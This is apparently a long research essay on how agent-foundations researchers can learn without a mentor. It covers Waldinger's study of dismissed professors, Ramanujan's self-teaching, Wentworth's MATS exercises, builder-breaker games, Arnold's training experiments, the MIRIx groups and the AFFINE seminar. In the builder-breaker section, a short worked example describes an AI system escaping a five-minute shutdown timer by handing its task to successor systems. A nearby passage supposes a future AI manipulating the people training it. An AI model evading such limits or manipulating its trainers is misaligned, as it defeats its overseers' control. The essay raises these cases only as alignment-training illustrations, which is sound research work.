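Matching can't remove differences that the records don't show. A perceptive student might recognise an unusually original scientist years before a prize committee does, and the same perceptiveness might later help the student choose good problems. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes.

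*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) measures how much the quality of a department's professors affected its doctoral students' careers. After 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from German universities. Some mathematics departments lost many of their best people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how promising their doctoral students were, so Waldinger could compare what became of the students. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. The dismissals must have disrupted the departments in other ways too, and they changed the whole department rather than just the supervisor. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than testimony, and it comes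 from mathematics, which, like agent foundations, people study with pencil and paper.

Neither study includes people who had no supervisor. The studies show that it matters who teaches a future researcher, but we can't use them to calculate how much worse off somebody with only books would be.

### Ramanujan and Carr's *Synopsis*

Srinivasa Ramanujan is the best-known example of somebody who learned mathematics from a book. At about sixteen he got hold of *Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure Mathematics*, which George Carr, an English tutor, had compiled for students preparing for examinations. G. H. Hardy (1937), in *The Indian Mathematician Ramanujan*, counted 6,165 theorems in it, with proofs that were often little more than cross-references. Ramanujan worked out the results himself and then found his own, which he wrote in notebooks, mostly without proofs. In January 1913 he sent a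 selection to Hardy in Cambridge. Some of the formulas completely baffled Hardy, and he concluded that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written them.

A bare list of theorems was enough for Ramanujan to reach first-rate original research, but his isolation held him back. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Ramanujan had only a vague idea of what a proof was, and he knew almost nothing about functions of a complex variable. He sent Hardy a formula for the number of primes below a given size that he believed was extremely accurate. It was wrong because it ignored certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function that make the number of primes fluctuate.

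Ramanujan arrived in Cambridge in 1914. Hardy thought it would be useless to make him start again from the beginning, and worried about damaging his confidence. Hardy taught him the parts of modern mathematics that Ramanujan most needed, and wrote that he had learned much more from Ramanujan than Ramanujan had from him.

Their work on partitions gives an idea of what each contributed. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring the order. There are five partitions of 4, for example: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Hardy and Ramanujan showed that for large n the number of partitions is approximately

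e^(π√(2n/3)) / (4n√3).

For n = 100, this gives about 199 million, but the true number is 190,569,292. Their full formula has more terms, and the first few reduce the error to 0.004. J. E. Littlewood, Hardy's longtime collaborator, later credited Ramanujan with insisting that such an accurate formula must exist when he and Hardy had proved much less. The proof relied on the theory of complex functions, which Ramanujan had known very little about in India.

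Hardy changed his mind about whether earlier teaching would have been good for Ramanujan. In 1920 he wrote that it would have made Ramanujan a greater but less original mathematician, and that the loss might have outweighed the gain. By 1937 he dismissed his concern about the loss as sentimentality. Either way, Ramanujan is one extraordinary person, and nobody knows what became of Carr's other readers.

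### Without a laser to switch on

Ramanujan could check his formulas by calculating, an advantage that a self-taught researcher in agent foundations usually lacks. If he had a formula for an infinite series, he could add up the first few terms and see whether they approached the right number. He didn't catch his mistake about primes because the fluctuations are small for the numbers he could reach by hand. Someone who proposes a new definition of a counterfactual can try it on the five-and-ten problem, but they can't calculate whether it is the definition the field needs.

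The laser builders also knew when they had failed, whereas a reader who has misunderstood why a definition matters may never find out. That makes Collins's results look more worrying for agent foundations. But the builders had to guess at physical details missing from the articles, and a published proof of Löb's theorem can contain every step. Collins thought lasers were probably an unusually good subject for his argument, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was in visible equipment. He noted that theorists in other studies hadn't been aware of learning much outside formal publications, but replied that people may not notice where they learned something. That may be true, but it leaves him with little direct evidence about theory.

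His finding about people who had the details but had never built a laser may carry over better. In agent foundations, the equivalent would be a distiller who understands a theory but has never proved anything new with it. Such a person can explain the theory's statements well, since Gelb's readers can check her examples without apparatus, but would probably be less useful for teaching someone how to do the research.

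Thurston's experience is more relevant to agent foundations. He suspected that written documents come closer to conveying a field's working knowledge in algebraic and symbolic subjects than in geometry. Much of the proof-based work in agent foundations is symbolic, so texts may teach it well. They are likely to be worse at teaching people how to choose what to formalise, because researchers often make that choice before they have any symbols to write down. Thurston also had about 1,200 people on his mailing list, enough to fill seminars in many cities. Agent foundations is far smaller, so readers are less likely to find others nearby who are stuck on the same passage.

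The group theorists agreed on what they had to prove, so they could tell whether a new volume proved what it was supposed to. Agent foundations has no such finished theorem to preserve, so writing everything down might protect some ideas that should be forgotten. But a theory with as few experts as infra-Bayesianism could lose them much faster than group theory did.

Waldinger's study is the strongest reason to expect that good supervision would help in agent foundations too, because it has the best design and the mathematicians in it worked without lab equipment. But German mathematicians in the 1930s largely agreed on which results were good, so Waldinger could measure success by professorships and publications in top journals. Agent foundations has no comparable measure, so it could take decades to find out whether a supervisor there had passed on good judgement.

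## Can the missing skills be taught through written exercises?

If it takes decades to learn whether a supervisor has passed on good judgement, learners need a quicker way to practise it. Garrabrant's fixed point exercises let them practise proofs. Several people have also written exercises for skills that are harder to define, such as turning a hunch into a definition or finding out why a promising idea fails.

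### John Wentworth's training

John Wentworth, who wrote the long study guide, used his MATS stream in summer 2022 to test his ideas about producing researchers. Each team of three had one person who specialised in theory, one who specialised in experiments, and a "distillitator", who wrote up the team's work and helped the others express their ideas. Wentworth thought people strong in even two of these areas were very hard to find.

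The distillitator draws out half-formed ideas, which is one of a supervisor's jobs. Wentworth heard from Nate Soares that at most two people can work on turning a vague intuition into mathematics, and that the second should only help the first. The helper asks for examples, summarises what they have understood and restates the argument. They avoid suggesting solutions, because they could easily replace a fragile idea with a different one by accident. This takes skill, but the helper doesn't have to know the answer.

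Wentworth wrote exercises for these and other skills. In one, a learner opens a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence of the abstract to sketch a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner complains whenever the example is too vague, though Wentworth found that almost everyone complains too little.

Rohan Subramani took part in a later run of the training, in late 2022, and described each day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. His group began this exercise with Brouwer's fixed point theorem, that every continuous function from a disc (including its edge) to itself has a fixed point. For example, a quarter-turn of the disc leaves the centre in place. The shape matters, because a quarter-turn of a ring moves every point.

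In another exercise, the learner takes a concept such as stable equilibrium and spends ten minutes listing things they had never thought of as examples of it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is too familiar, but two supermarket queues might count, because people join the shorter one and so keep the lengths about equal. Wentworth calls this a framing exercise, but it gives practice in recognising an existing concept in new places, which is easier than finding the right concept.

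Subramani's group practised that too. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings, with as few assumptions as possible. Everyone then took one group's definition, looked for mistakes in it and asked what would go wrong if a safety scheme relied on it. Subramani had never thought of trying this and found it very useful. None of them believed they had found the right definition.

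He also liked an exercise that asked him to choose a piece of mathematics slightly beyond his grasp, learn it and write a distillation, although he spent the week on the learning and didn't finish the writing. He also spent an hour writing down everything he knew about alignment, which went well enough that he planned to do it again.

Other exercises were too hard for Subramani. In one, participants had to write a program for an imaginary computer that finishes any calculation within microseconds. The program might, for instance, find human concepts inside a neural network. The exercise was meant to reveal which difficulties remain when computing power is unlimited, but he never reached them because he couldn't think how to begin. In the week on experiments, participants trained a small image classifier and studied how its errors changed as its internal settings varied. He and some others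 didn't get far, and another participant recalled struggling with the same exercises.

Wentworth agreed in the comments that many of the exercises probably needed more time and attention than he had given them. Sessions ran four days a week for six weeks, and most lasted about an hour. He had since recorded lectures on the linear algebra that people had lacked. He also warned that people who read through the list will dismiss some exercises that would help them, so it is hard to avoid trying them all. Someone working alone from the written list could easily skip the exercises they most need.

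Wentworth thought he had got only one exercise really wrong. In the conjecture workshop, participants were supposed to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical statement and try to prove it, but many of them defined a concept and stopped there. He realised he should have stressed that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. "An agent that searches for proofs" is only a concept, whereas "an agent that searches for proofs for long enough will take the five" is a claim someone can try to prove. Subramani found the workshop exciting but couldn't think of a suitable conjecture, so he used a statement that didn't really make sense.

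One sentence on the page would have helped, as it would have helped the builders who put their capacitor on the bench. But Wentworth had run the workshop before with people who hadn't needed that sentence, and he found out it was missing by watching a new group go wrong. A written exercise can improve this way only if its author learns what readers did with it.

### What the participants did next

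People told Wentworth they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he didn't claim that the exercises worked. He had no idea how often people would need to repeat a workshop, or whether the skills would last. He thought it would take about a year to train researchers with skills like his own. Besides technical study, they would need to spend a month or more on each of several very hard problems, trying to solve them outright.

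The immediate research output was modest. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* describes eight days that one team from the summer 2022 programme spent trying to make an intuitive argument about neural networks precise. The argument is that a network that compresses its training data needs fewer weights to store it, so the other weights can vary without making the network worse. The team made some progress but thought specialists probably knew all of it already.

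Subramani finished the training preferring theory and writing to experiments. He then founded Aether, which works on the safety of AI agents built from language models, and did research at Berkeley and Toronto, according to *Rohan Subramani* from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He joined Coefficient Giving in May 2026 and makes grants there. Thomas Larsen, who helped polish the infra-Bayesian problem sheet, was in Wentworth's summer 2022 stream. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* records that he then joined a stream under Soares, worked at MIRI, founded an organisation that lobbied for AI safety and became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI.

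Both men have had successful careers in AI safety, but neither now works mainly on agent foundations. Nobody seems to have published a list of what the other participants went on to do. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% described their current work as alignment research, either in a job or independently. That figure covers every mentor's stream, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. Even a figure for Wentworth's stream alone would not isolate the effect of the exercises, because his participants also had a mentor.

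### Builder and breaker

Wentworth's training included a group exercise called the game tree of alignment. Participants list strategies for making AI safe, then ways each could fail, then repairs, then ways the repairs could fail. Other researchers call much the same exercise builder-breaker. The builder proposes a complete plan, and the breaker, who can be the same person, looks for the reason it won't work.

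An unsigned *Alignment Game Tree* contains a good short round. The builder proposes to limit the harm an AI system can do by giving it limited resources and a timer that stops it after five minutes. The breaker replies that the system could hand its task to another five-minute system, which could do the same, and so on forever. The builder suggests banning successors, but then somebody has to define exactly what a successor is, including whether a person who follows instructions left by the system counts as one. The builder then proposes a system that truly wants to do the job itself within five minutes. The breaker answers that defining what it means for a system to want this is as hard as the original problem.

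The players started with a timer and ended with questions about successors and goals, which are central to agent foundations. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski recommends the game partly because it leads to such questions. He asks readers to play until they have a vague but plausible plan, then note which terms they would have to define before anyone could judge it. Words such as "agent", "values" and "optimisation" tend to recur. The exercise gives practice in framing because the learner finds a reason to define a term and gets some idea of what the definition must achieve.

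According to Demski, the breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or describe a case in which every assumption holds but the plan still fails. A good counterexample rules out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only small technical faults, the builder may have a promising idea that needs to be stated more formally. Demski sees the two players as cooperating, with the builder responsible for not missing good plans and the breaker for not accepting bad ones.

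Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, advises newcomers to spend five or ten times as much effort on breaking alignment proposals as they otherwise would. They might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those along with some from the literature. He considers this one of his few most important pieces of advice. Criticising proposals gives people concepts for their next attempt, so it also makes them better at building proposals. He also wants them to draw bold general lessons from each failure, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack those lessons too.

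He recommends starting with full proposals because people who work only on components won't learn about "shell games", in which the hard part of a problem keeps moving to another part of the plan. Somebody could design an excellent five-minute timer without noticing that the difficulty had moved to the definition of a successor. A player has to follow the difficulty through several plans to learn to spot this. The advice fits the history of the chicken rule, which prevented one misleading proof but made another possible.

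Lauro Langosco's *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) gives written instructions for a game of proposing plans and finding flaws in them, played alone or with others. It includes advice for people who can't think of a plan or can't find a flaw in one. Langosco knows of no better substitute than repeated rounds of the game for the trial and error by which other scientists develop research taste. But Langosco advises players who can't break a plan to show it to other people, and considers discussion an important part of the exercise.

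Alex Turner objected to the game in the comments on Demski's post. He thought that players who treat every speculative danger as real end up with contorted plans and abandon simpler ones that might have worked. He would rather find out when the danger arises, by experiment if necessary. Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample by arguing that it is improbable or by running a test. Turner accepted that his complaint was about how people usually play. They still disagreed about how much experiments on today's systems could reveal about much more capable ones.

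The game is hard to score when nobody can calculate how likely a plan is to fail. In Demski's example, a plan fails only if ten coins all land tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, and the players can discuss whether that is too high. But if a plan depends on whether a future AI system will learn to manipulate the people training it, nobody can calculate the chance, and even two experienced researchers may disagree about whether the breaker has won.

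There is little evidence that the game improves people's choice of problems. Wentworth cites Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who had spent years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. Within months of adopting a similar method, Christiano was working on how to find human concepts inside an AI system's model of the world. Wentworth had reached the same problem by another route and takes the agreement as a good sign, but he is judging the exercise by whether it led someone to his own conclusion.

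### Raymond Arnold's experiments

Raymond Arnold of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, has tried to train thinking skills using problems with definite answers. When he announced the project in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he said it was too early to tell whether it worked and that he would give up if it didn't. Six months later, in *Rationality Research Report* (2024), he explained that AI safety had too few mentors, so he wanted ways to teach tacit skills without them.

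Arnold's exercises take about three hours. The learner tackles a confusing problem, sees the right answer, and then considers which of their strategies helped. Arnold used physics puzzles, video games, difficult science questions and a small program whose bug people had to find without running the code. He varied the subjects as much as possible so that people would learn to approach unfamiliar problems, not just get good at one type. In longer sessions, participants applied the same strategies to their own plans.

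He estimated that he needed 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the physics puzzles, and 30 to 50 hours over some months to improve at a video game. He found this practice exhausting, and it used up his best working hours. He ran a one-day workshop while MATS scholars were in the building, then worked individually with three of them. He concluded that people's skill gaps differed so much that he wasn't sure how to teach them all with one programme. He reported no measurements of how much the scholars improved.

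Getting better at physics puzzles may not make somebody better at research. One commenter thought that a strategy such as breaking a skill into parts is useful mostly because of what a person knows about the subject, so practising it in general form would soon stop helping. Another replied that experiments on transferring skills often test people who barely understand the first subject. Experts do see connections, as when an economist notices supply and demand in an unfamiliar situation. Arnold later had somebody review the research and came away thinking that a few methods had worked, but that there were hardly any good experiments on the kind of training he had in mind.

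He went on to run several longer workshops in 2024. One participant, a research lead at an AI safety organisation, solved three levels of a puzzle game and then realised that in each one he had ruled out possibilities too early because he was sure he knew how the game worked. He noticed this only by keeping a log as he worked and thinking back over his approach afterwards. This is useful for a researcher to learn about himself, but he was already interested in this kind of practice, and he wrote soon after the workshop, before he could know whether it had changed his research.

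Arnold has also tested whether his own habits last. He once gave a 10% chance that six months later he would still be advising colleagues to make several plans and choose the best. By then, he had done so more than once in the previous week. This is better than relying on memory, because he wrote the prediction down in advance, but it measures whether he used the technique, not whether it improved the plans.

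By early 2025 he had spent about six months on the project, spread over a year and a half. He described his progress as promising but not enough to convince a sceptic, and hoped to have more visible achievements in about a year. He doesn't seem to have published a comparison between people who did the training and similar people who didn't. One critic could think of only two people who had become impressive researchers through deliberate practice, Soares and Turner, and estimated that it had taken them the equivalent of one or two years of full-time work, including a lot of technical study.

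### Who checks the answer?

One of Wentworth's exercises used a physical test to check participants' answers. He set up a curved toy-car track on a table and asked them to place a cup where a metal ball would land after rolling off the end. They could ask for any measurements and aimed to get it right on the first try.

Suppose the ball drops a height H along the track, leaves it horizontally and falls a further height h to the floor. If all the energy from the first drop goes into forward motion, the ball lands 2√(Hh) from the end of the track. With H = 30 cm and h = 80 cm, that is 98 cm. But a solid ball also spins as it rolls, which takes up two-sevenths of the energy, so it lands only about 83 cm away. A group that forgot the spin would see the ball miss the cup by 15 cm and know at once that their model was wrong, though they would still have to work out why.

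Wentworth also had people estimate how long each part of a program would take and then run it. Learners can do exercises like this alone, because running the program shows them how close their estimates were. A careful reader or a proof-checking program can likewise find a faulty step in a proof. Learners can also check their own predictions if they write them down and the result arrives soon enough to learn from.

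Exercises about definitions or plans need someone to judge the answers. When Wentworth asked groups to design experiments, he wanted ways of observing a system that might reveal something unexpected, not tests of a single hypothesis. He admitted that the exercise relied heavily on his feedback to each group. In the boundaries exercise, learners could check whether a definition was consistent but could not look up whether it captured what matters about a boundary. The conjecture workshop needed both kinds of checking, because even a perfect proof of Subramani's conjecture would not have shown that the conjecture was worth proving.

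Some of this judging requires little expertise, since even a partner who knows nothing about the subject can point out that an example is too vague. When Subramani presented his plans to Wentworth, he thought he gained most from Wentworth's interesting incidental remarks, and that people could get the same benefit by reading a lot of Wentworth's posts. He added that the session would have helped more if his plan had been more concrete. An expert has little to judge until the learner has produced something definite, so solitary exercises may be worth doing before meeting a mentor, even if they can't replace one.

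One of Arnold's ideas was to have experts in several fields describe real situations from their work and record what they would do next and why. Learners would answer first and then compare their answers with the experts'. He thought this would take a very long time and might not work well. Agent foundations already has material for a smaller version. A reader could study the rule of playing chicken with the universe, spend a day trying to break it and only then read about Troll Bridge. That would be a round of builder-breaker with a known solution, and it would let people try a problem before reading about it, as Matolcsi wished he had.

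A reader who found a different flaw would still need someone to judge whether it was real. The answers to questions of taste would also depend on who wrote them. Arnold wanted experts from fields where people agree on what expertise looks like, but in agent foundations, Wentworth and Kosoy recommend different mathematics.

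## Can a study group do a mentor's work?

Learners with no expert to judge their unfinished ideas can at least try them out on each other. Soares wanted a study partner mainly to catch his mistakes, but MIRI thought small groups could also do original research. It paid the expenses of local groups called MIRIx, and in 2019 its researchers wrote them a handbook, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. Much of it is about how one person can help another turn a hunch into a definite claim.

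### Transmitters and receivers

MIRI recommends that mostly two people talk in any five-minute stretch, however many are in the room. One, the transmitter, tries to convey something, such as a confusion or a chain of reasoning, and the other, the receiver, tries to understand it. The receiver restates the idea in different words so that the transmitter can check that it was understood, and writes it down as formally as possible. Receivers tend to mistake an idea for one they already know, so they look for at least two interpretations and ask a question that would distinguish them. They assume the idea is interesting and hold back criticism until it is clear, after which they can criticize it freely.

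Suppose the transmitter feels that a rational agent should trust its own future beliefs, but can't say what this means. The receiver writes P₀ for the agent's probabilities today and P₁ for its probabilities tomorrow, and offers two readings. In the first, today's probability for an event A equals the average of what the agent expects tomorrow's to be:

P₀(A) = E₀[P₁(A)].

In the second, an agent that found out today that tomorrow's probability would be p would adopt p at once:

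P₀(A | P₁(A) = p) = p.

The receiver then looks for a case that fits one reading but not the other. Let A be rain on Sunday, which the agent gives a probability of 0.5 today. The agent expects that tomorrow it will give rain a probability of 0.1 if rain is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. The average of these is also 0.5, so the first condition holds. But if the agent learned that tomorrow's probability would be 0.9, it could be certain of a dry Sunday, so the second condition fails. The transmitter sees immediately that this isn't trust and that the second reading was the intended one.

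The receiver can now look for a counterexample. Suppose the agent has just seen a coin land heads but knows that by tomorrow it will have forgotten and will give heads a probability of 0.5. That is no reason to be less sure today. The second condition therefore makes sense only for an agent that expects to remember what it knows now. Within a few minutes, the pair have written a formula and found an assumption it was missing.

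Neither learner had to be an expert, but an expert would have recognised the second formula as the reflection principle, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s, and would have known that forgetting is a standard objection to it. An expert might also have had a view on whether the principle helps with agents that build successors, which the two learners could take weeks to find out.

MIRI also asks everyone else in the room to watch for moments when the pair talk past each other, or agree that something makes sense when neither understands it. These observers do less than about a tenth of the talking, though an interruption sometimes leads to a change of roles. If nobody has an idea to convey, the receiver can play a "mischievous Socrates" and ask awkward questions about things that seem basic.

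The receiver does much the same job as the helper in Wentworth's training. MIRI based the advice on its own research conversations among people who already knew the field, so its experience doesn't show how well two beginners would manage. Its researchers called these models of group life half-baked and told readers to treat them as true in spirit but false in detail.

### The case against studying first

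MIRI also wanted groups to drop the idea that research means studying what others have found and then contributing something new. There will always be more to read, and nobody can predict how much a person needs to know before they can think for themselves, so people who wait until they are ready may wait indefinitely. People who decide to "just read papers" also assume, without noticing, that someone else knows exactly what they need to learn.

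The alternative is for a group to start from its members' own questions and go back to the papers when they need them to answer a question. The members begin by listing things they don't know how to do or find confusing. If nobody can think of any, they try to explain how to solve the whole problem until they get stuck. They choose the question that interests them most, look for the simplest case that still confuses them, and work on their claims until each is definitely true or false. If they reach a result, they write it up properly, partly because writing improves their understanding. MIRI advised groups to spend fewer than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third.

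Part of the reason was the state of the field. MIRI compared alignment to an iron cube, one metre on each side and weighing about 16,000 pounds. Lifting it would take roughly 150 people, but only about ten can stand around it. Local groups were supposed to let more people work on the problem, but they would be of little use if they all asked the same questions with the same assumptions, so MIRI didn't want to become the authority on how to think about embedded agency.

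This is convincing as advice against procrastination, and it fits Turner's experience of remembering the mathematics he used. Its weak point is the choice of question. MIRI wrote that progress comes much more easily when "your own taste drives you forward", but a newcomer's taste is largely untrained. A group can quickly tell whether its members now understand something that confused them an hour ago, but it can't judge as easily whether that was worth understanding.

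MIRI accepted this drawback. It told groups to let themselves be distracted by mathematics that seemed irrelevant, because it might turn out to matter and would build their ability either way. It also told people who were sure their first five ideas would be wrong to write them down anyway and try to make them work, to find out what goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to learn to do research, provided that somebody eventually notices when a whole line of questions has led nowhere.

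### What the MIRIx groups left behind

MIRIx began when Garrabrant and a few others wanted to run events like MIRI's own workshops. They called them something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI objected that the name made MIRI sound like the organiser. MIRI suggested "MIRIx" instead, after TEDx, the independently run versions of TED conferences.

MIRI set few conditions. According to its page about the programme, a workshop could be friends reading a paper together and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. A MIRI researcher would sometimes attend the first meeting, in person or by video, to give tutorials and answer questions. MIRI hoped to expose more people to the problems, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find people to hire. The groups were therefore meant to lead people to experienced researchers as well as to let them work without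 any.

Garrabrant is the obvious success among the people who started the groups. He was at the University of California, Los Angeles, and there was a MIRIx group in the city. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Three of the six authors were at his university, and Demski was at another university in Los Angeles.

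They proposed a test based on a sequence of numbers that grows very quickly. The first is 3³, or 27. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers containing that many 3s, and people will probably never know its first digit. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which says that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Someone who has to guess quickly whether a later number in the sequence begins with a 1 should therefore assign a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

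A programmer could build in this answer, so the test is only interesting for an algorithm that finds it by a general method. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm looks for short programs that pick out a class of sentences containing the new one, then checks what proportion of the sentences it has had time to settle in that class are true. Other short programs search for a subclass in which the proportion is different, and the algorithm chooses the probability that holds up best against these searches. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its answers approach the right probability whenever no program that runs fast enough can distinguish the truths and falsehoods in a sequence from flips of a biased coin. They left open whether an algorithm could pass this test and also settle on consistent probabilities for every sentence. Garrabrant developed logical induction soon afterwards.

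Devising the test was partly framing, because it gave researchers a minimum standard for any method of this kind. It would be strong evidence for study groups if a study group devised it, but the paper credits MIRI's support and doesn't mention a local group. Its authors also weren't typical beginners. Demski had published on the problem in 2012, and both he and Garrabrant listed MIRI as one of their affiliations. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that MIRI was hiring Garrabrant and attributed the hire to a successful fundraiser and MIRI's own summer workshops.

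The outcomes of the other groups are harder to trace. When MIRI announced the handbook in 2019, it reported that a group was starting in Irvine, a small one was restarting in Seattle, and the organisers in Vancouver were looking for more people. MIRI discontinued the programme in 2024. The final list has fifteen groups, in cities from Canberra to Zurich, including Seattle and Vancouver but not Irvine. Vanessa Kosoy is listed as a contact, apparently for Tel Aviv, but she may already have been doing research when she took on the role. The list has no dates or results, so some groups may have stopped meeting years earlier, and others may have contributed to work that nobody has counted.

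The handbook hints at why such groups are fragile. MIRI advised founders to start with one or two other people and choose a schedule that suited this core, because no schedule would suit everybody. It suggested aiming for 70 to 90% of the people to be the same from meeting to meeting. University groups needed younger students to take over when the older ones graduated. The groups also lost much of what they were supposed to lead to when MIRI stopped running its own workshops.

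### A month in a chateau

AFFINE gave learners far more time together than an occasional afternoon. Thirty participants lived in a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Attendance was free. A private funder covered the budget of at least $179,520, which the organisers had planned for about 35 people, or roughly $5,100 each. Most participants had some background in science, technology or mathematics, but their knowledge of alignment varied. AFFINE had particularly wanted people who hadn't yet had a chance to study alignment in depth.

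The organisers relied on peers partly because there are too few good mentors, and partly because they thought following a mentor discourages the initiative they were looking for. Participants were meant to read about a topic, discuss it with others and then teach it, usually to one person at a time. An app collected useful material and let people list topics they were willing to explain, so that others could book sessions with them. The organisers scheduled talks and workshops four days a week, and participants arranged their own sessions on two more. AFFINE reports in its retrospective that people gained most of their expertise from one another.

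The original plan would have kept participants in fixed groups of three to five for the second and third weeks. Linda Linsefors, who had organised similar events, objected in the comments on Manifund. One of the organisers, plex, also preferred looser groups. Fixed teams help people who are trying to produce something new together, because they get to know one another's thinking. At a seminar about existing ideas, plex argued, people gain more by moving around and teaching what they have just learned to people who haven't heard it yet.

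Benson-Tilsen recommended groups even smaller than the planned ones. He pointed to yeshivas, Jewish religious schools where, as he understood it, students usually study in pairs. He also wanted time for solitary thinking, such as two-hour walks. He worried that regular presentations would push people to produce something presentable, so he suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a very basic question, described how they had kept thinking about it and explained why the obvious answers didn't satisfy them.

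He was right to worry. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned. The participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory session and told everyone to stop, because far too much of their effort was going into legible output, meaning work that outsiders could easily recognise as an achievement. The organisers said they wanted ambitious theoretical work and "not anything you can make significant headway on in a month". One attendee was very impressed and had never heard of organisers doing this at another event.

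AFFINE believes that participants eventually understood the message, though it admits that it can't measure this. Its evidence is the number of whiteboards that people filled and refilled instead of reading or writing papers. But whiteboards could fill up whether people were thinking deeply or repeating themselves. The episode also shows a limit of learning from peers. Thirty able people who talked to one another every day had drifted together towards the wrong aim, and the organisers had to point this out.

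### Rating the month

Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its long-term effect on their mental state at 8.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and would have considered asking more than ten for a small favour, such as reviewing a post. They had also kept to most of the plans they made there.

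These are the participants' own ratings, and AFFINE doesn't report how many of the thirty replied. People who have spent a free month in a chateau with interesting company are likely to recommend it whether or not they became better researchers. Nobody can know after a month how the seminar will affect their productivity in the long term. The figure for their model of the problem is closest to the seminar's purpose, but it measures how much their thinking changed, not whether it improved. The organisers could have tested for improvement by giving everyone the same flawed alignment proposal in the first and last weeks, and asking an expert to judge the criticisms without knowing which came first.

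AFFINE had no comparison group, although the online version it ran over the same month came close. Bagiński and Roberts expected people to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on it. Remote participants could watch the main talks, join Saturday discussions and write to people at the chateau, but they didn't get mentored projects. If both groups had answered the same questions, comparing their answers would have given a rough idea of what living among other learners added, even though the online group also spent far less time on the material. The retrospective reports no results for the online group.

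AFFINE also does not show what peers can do by themselves. The retrospective lists nineteen mentors, almost two for every three participants. They include Mayer, who had doubted that the organisers knew how to teach research skills. Some mentors came for only part of the month, and at least one talk was remote, but participants could ask a mentor for a private conversation about how to do research. Mentors' availability was also hard to predict. Only five of the twelve named in the call for applications appear on the final list.

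Research output can't settle the matter either, because AFFINE didn't ask for any. Its organisers said in advance that they didn't expect promising new results within the month, or even within the year-long fellowship they hoped would follow. Some participants worked in governance or public communication, or hoped to, and didn't want to be researchers. They told AFFINE that the seminar was much more useful to them than events about governance. Following the arguments may have been enough for them.

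### What peers could and couldn't supply

Peers seem best at drawing out half-formed ideas. A receiver needs patience and some skill at formalising, which another learner may have. Someone who shares the transmitter's confusion may even be less tempted than an expert to replace the idea with a familiar one. Peers can also correct errors they don't share, as with the agent that gets the weather backwards. A counterexample is easy to check once somebody has thought of it.

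Study group members also keep one another working. A MIRIx member had a date for the next meeting, and MIRI suggested asking newcomers for something small, such as a ten-minute talk at their third meeting, then gradually asking for more. At AFFINE, anyone who offered to explain a topic might have to do so the next day. Friendships can keep some of this going after the event, and the figure of 7.3 contacts is encouraging, though one month is a short time. Benson-Tilsen thought that learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years, with occasional feedback, and that without longer support much of what people learned in the month might be wasted. The longer fellowship had not begun when AFFINE later requested funding.

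Participants could help one another less with choosing problems and recognising dead ends. A group can list its questions and pick the most interesting, but its members have seen few lines of research fail. Benson-Tilsen wanted AFFINE to select people who understood that a plausible idea can be wrong, and that trying to refute it often reveals this quickly. In his view, people who study minds that don't exist yet have to construct their own feedback by reasoning. Peers can do that for one another if they already have the habit, but he said he didn't know how to instil it.

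Other learners can't show how an expert thinks, and at AFFINE the mentors did this. Other learners' recommendations also carry little weight with funders and employers. MIRIx avoided this problem by letting MIRI look for people to invite and hire, so MIRI could judge them itself. AFFINE planned to choose about ten people for its fellowship partly by how well they had helped others learn. Peers' opinions would then have served as a kind of reference, but being helpful isn't the same as being good at research. Richard Ngo, who later became one of the mentors, had already objected that choosing "decent team players" was a bad way to find outstanding scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting candidates.

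For future seminars, the organisers want more peer learning, with fewer scheduled activities and more time at the whiteboard. They also want the app to match people by their own ideas about the problem; the first version was built more around articles. But they plan to add workshops on skills such as builder-breaker, and to assign each participant a mentor for open-ended guidance.

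## What changes when a mentor is added?

The clearest way to find out what a mentor adds would be to give similar people the same texts and assign mentors to only some of them. Nobody in agent foundations has tried this. But several mentored programmes use material that anyone can study alone, so we can roughly compare their results with those of solitary readers.

### Dovetail's first four fellows

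Alex Altair, who runs the Dovetail research group, had an unusual record for a supervisor. Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes him as a former MIRI fellow, a former MATS scholar and a "two-time college dropout". When he wrote *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum, which seemed to be going well. He also wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

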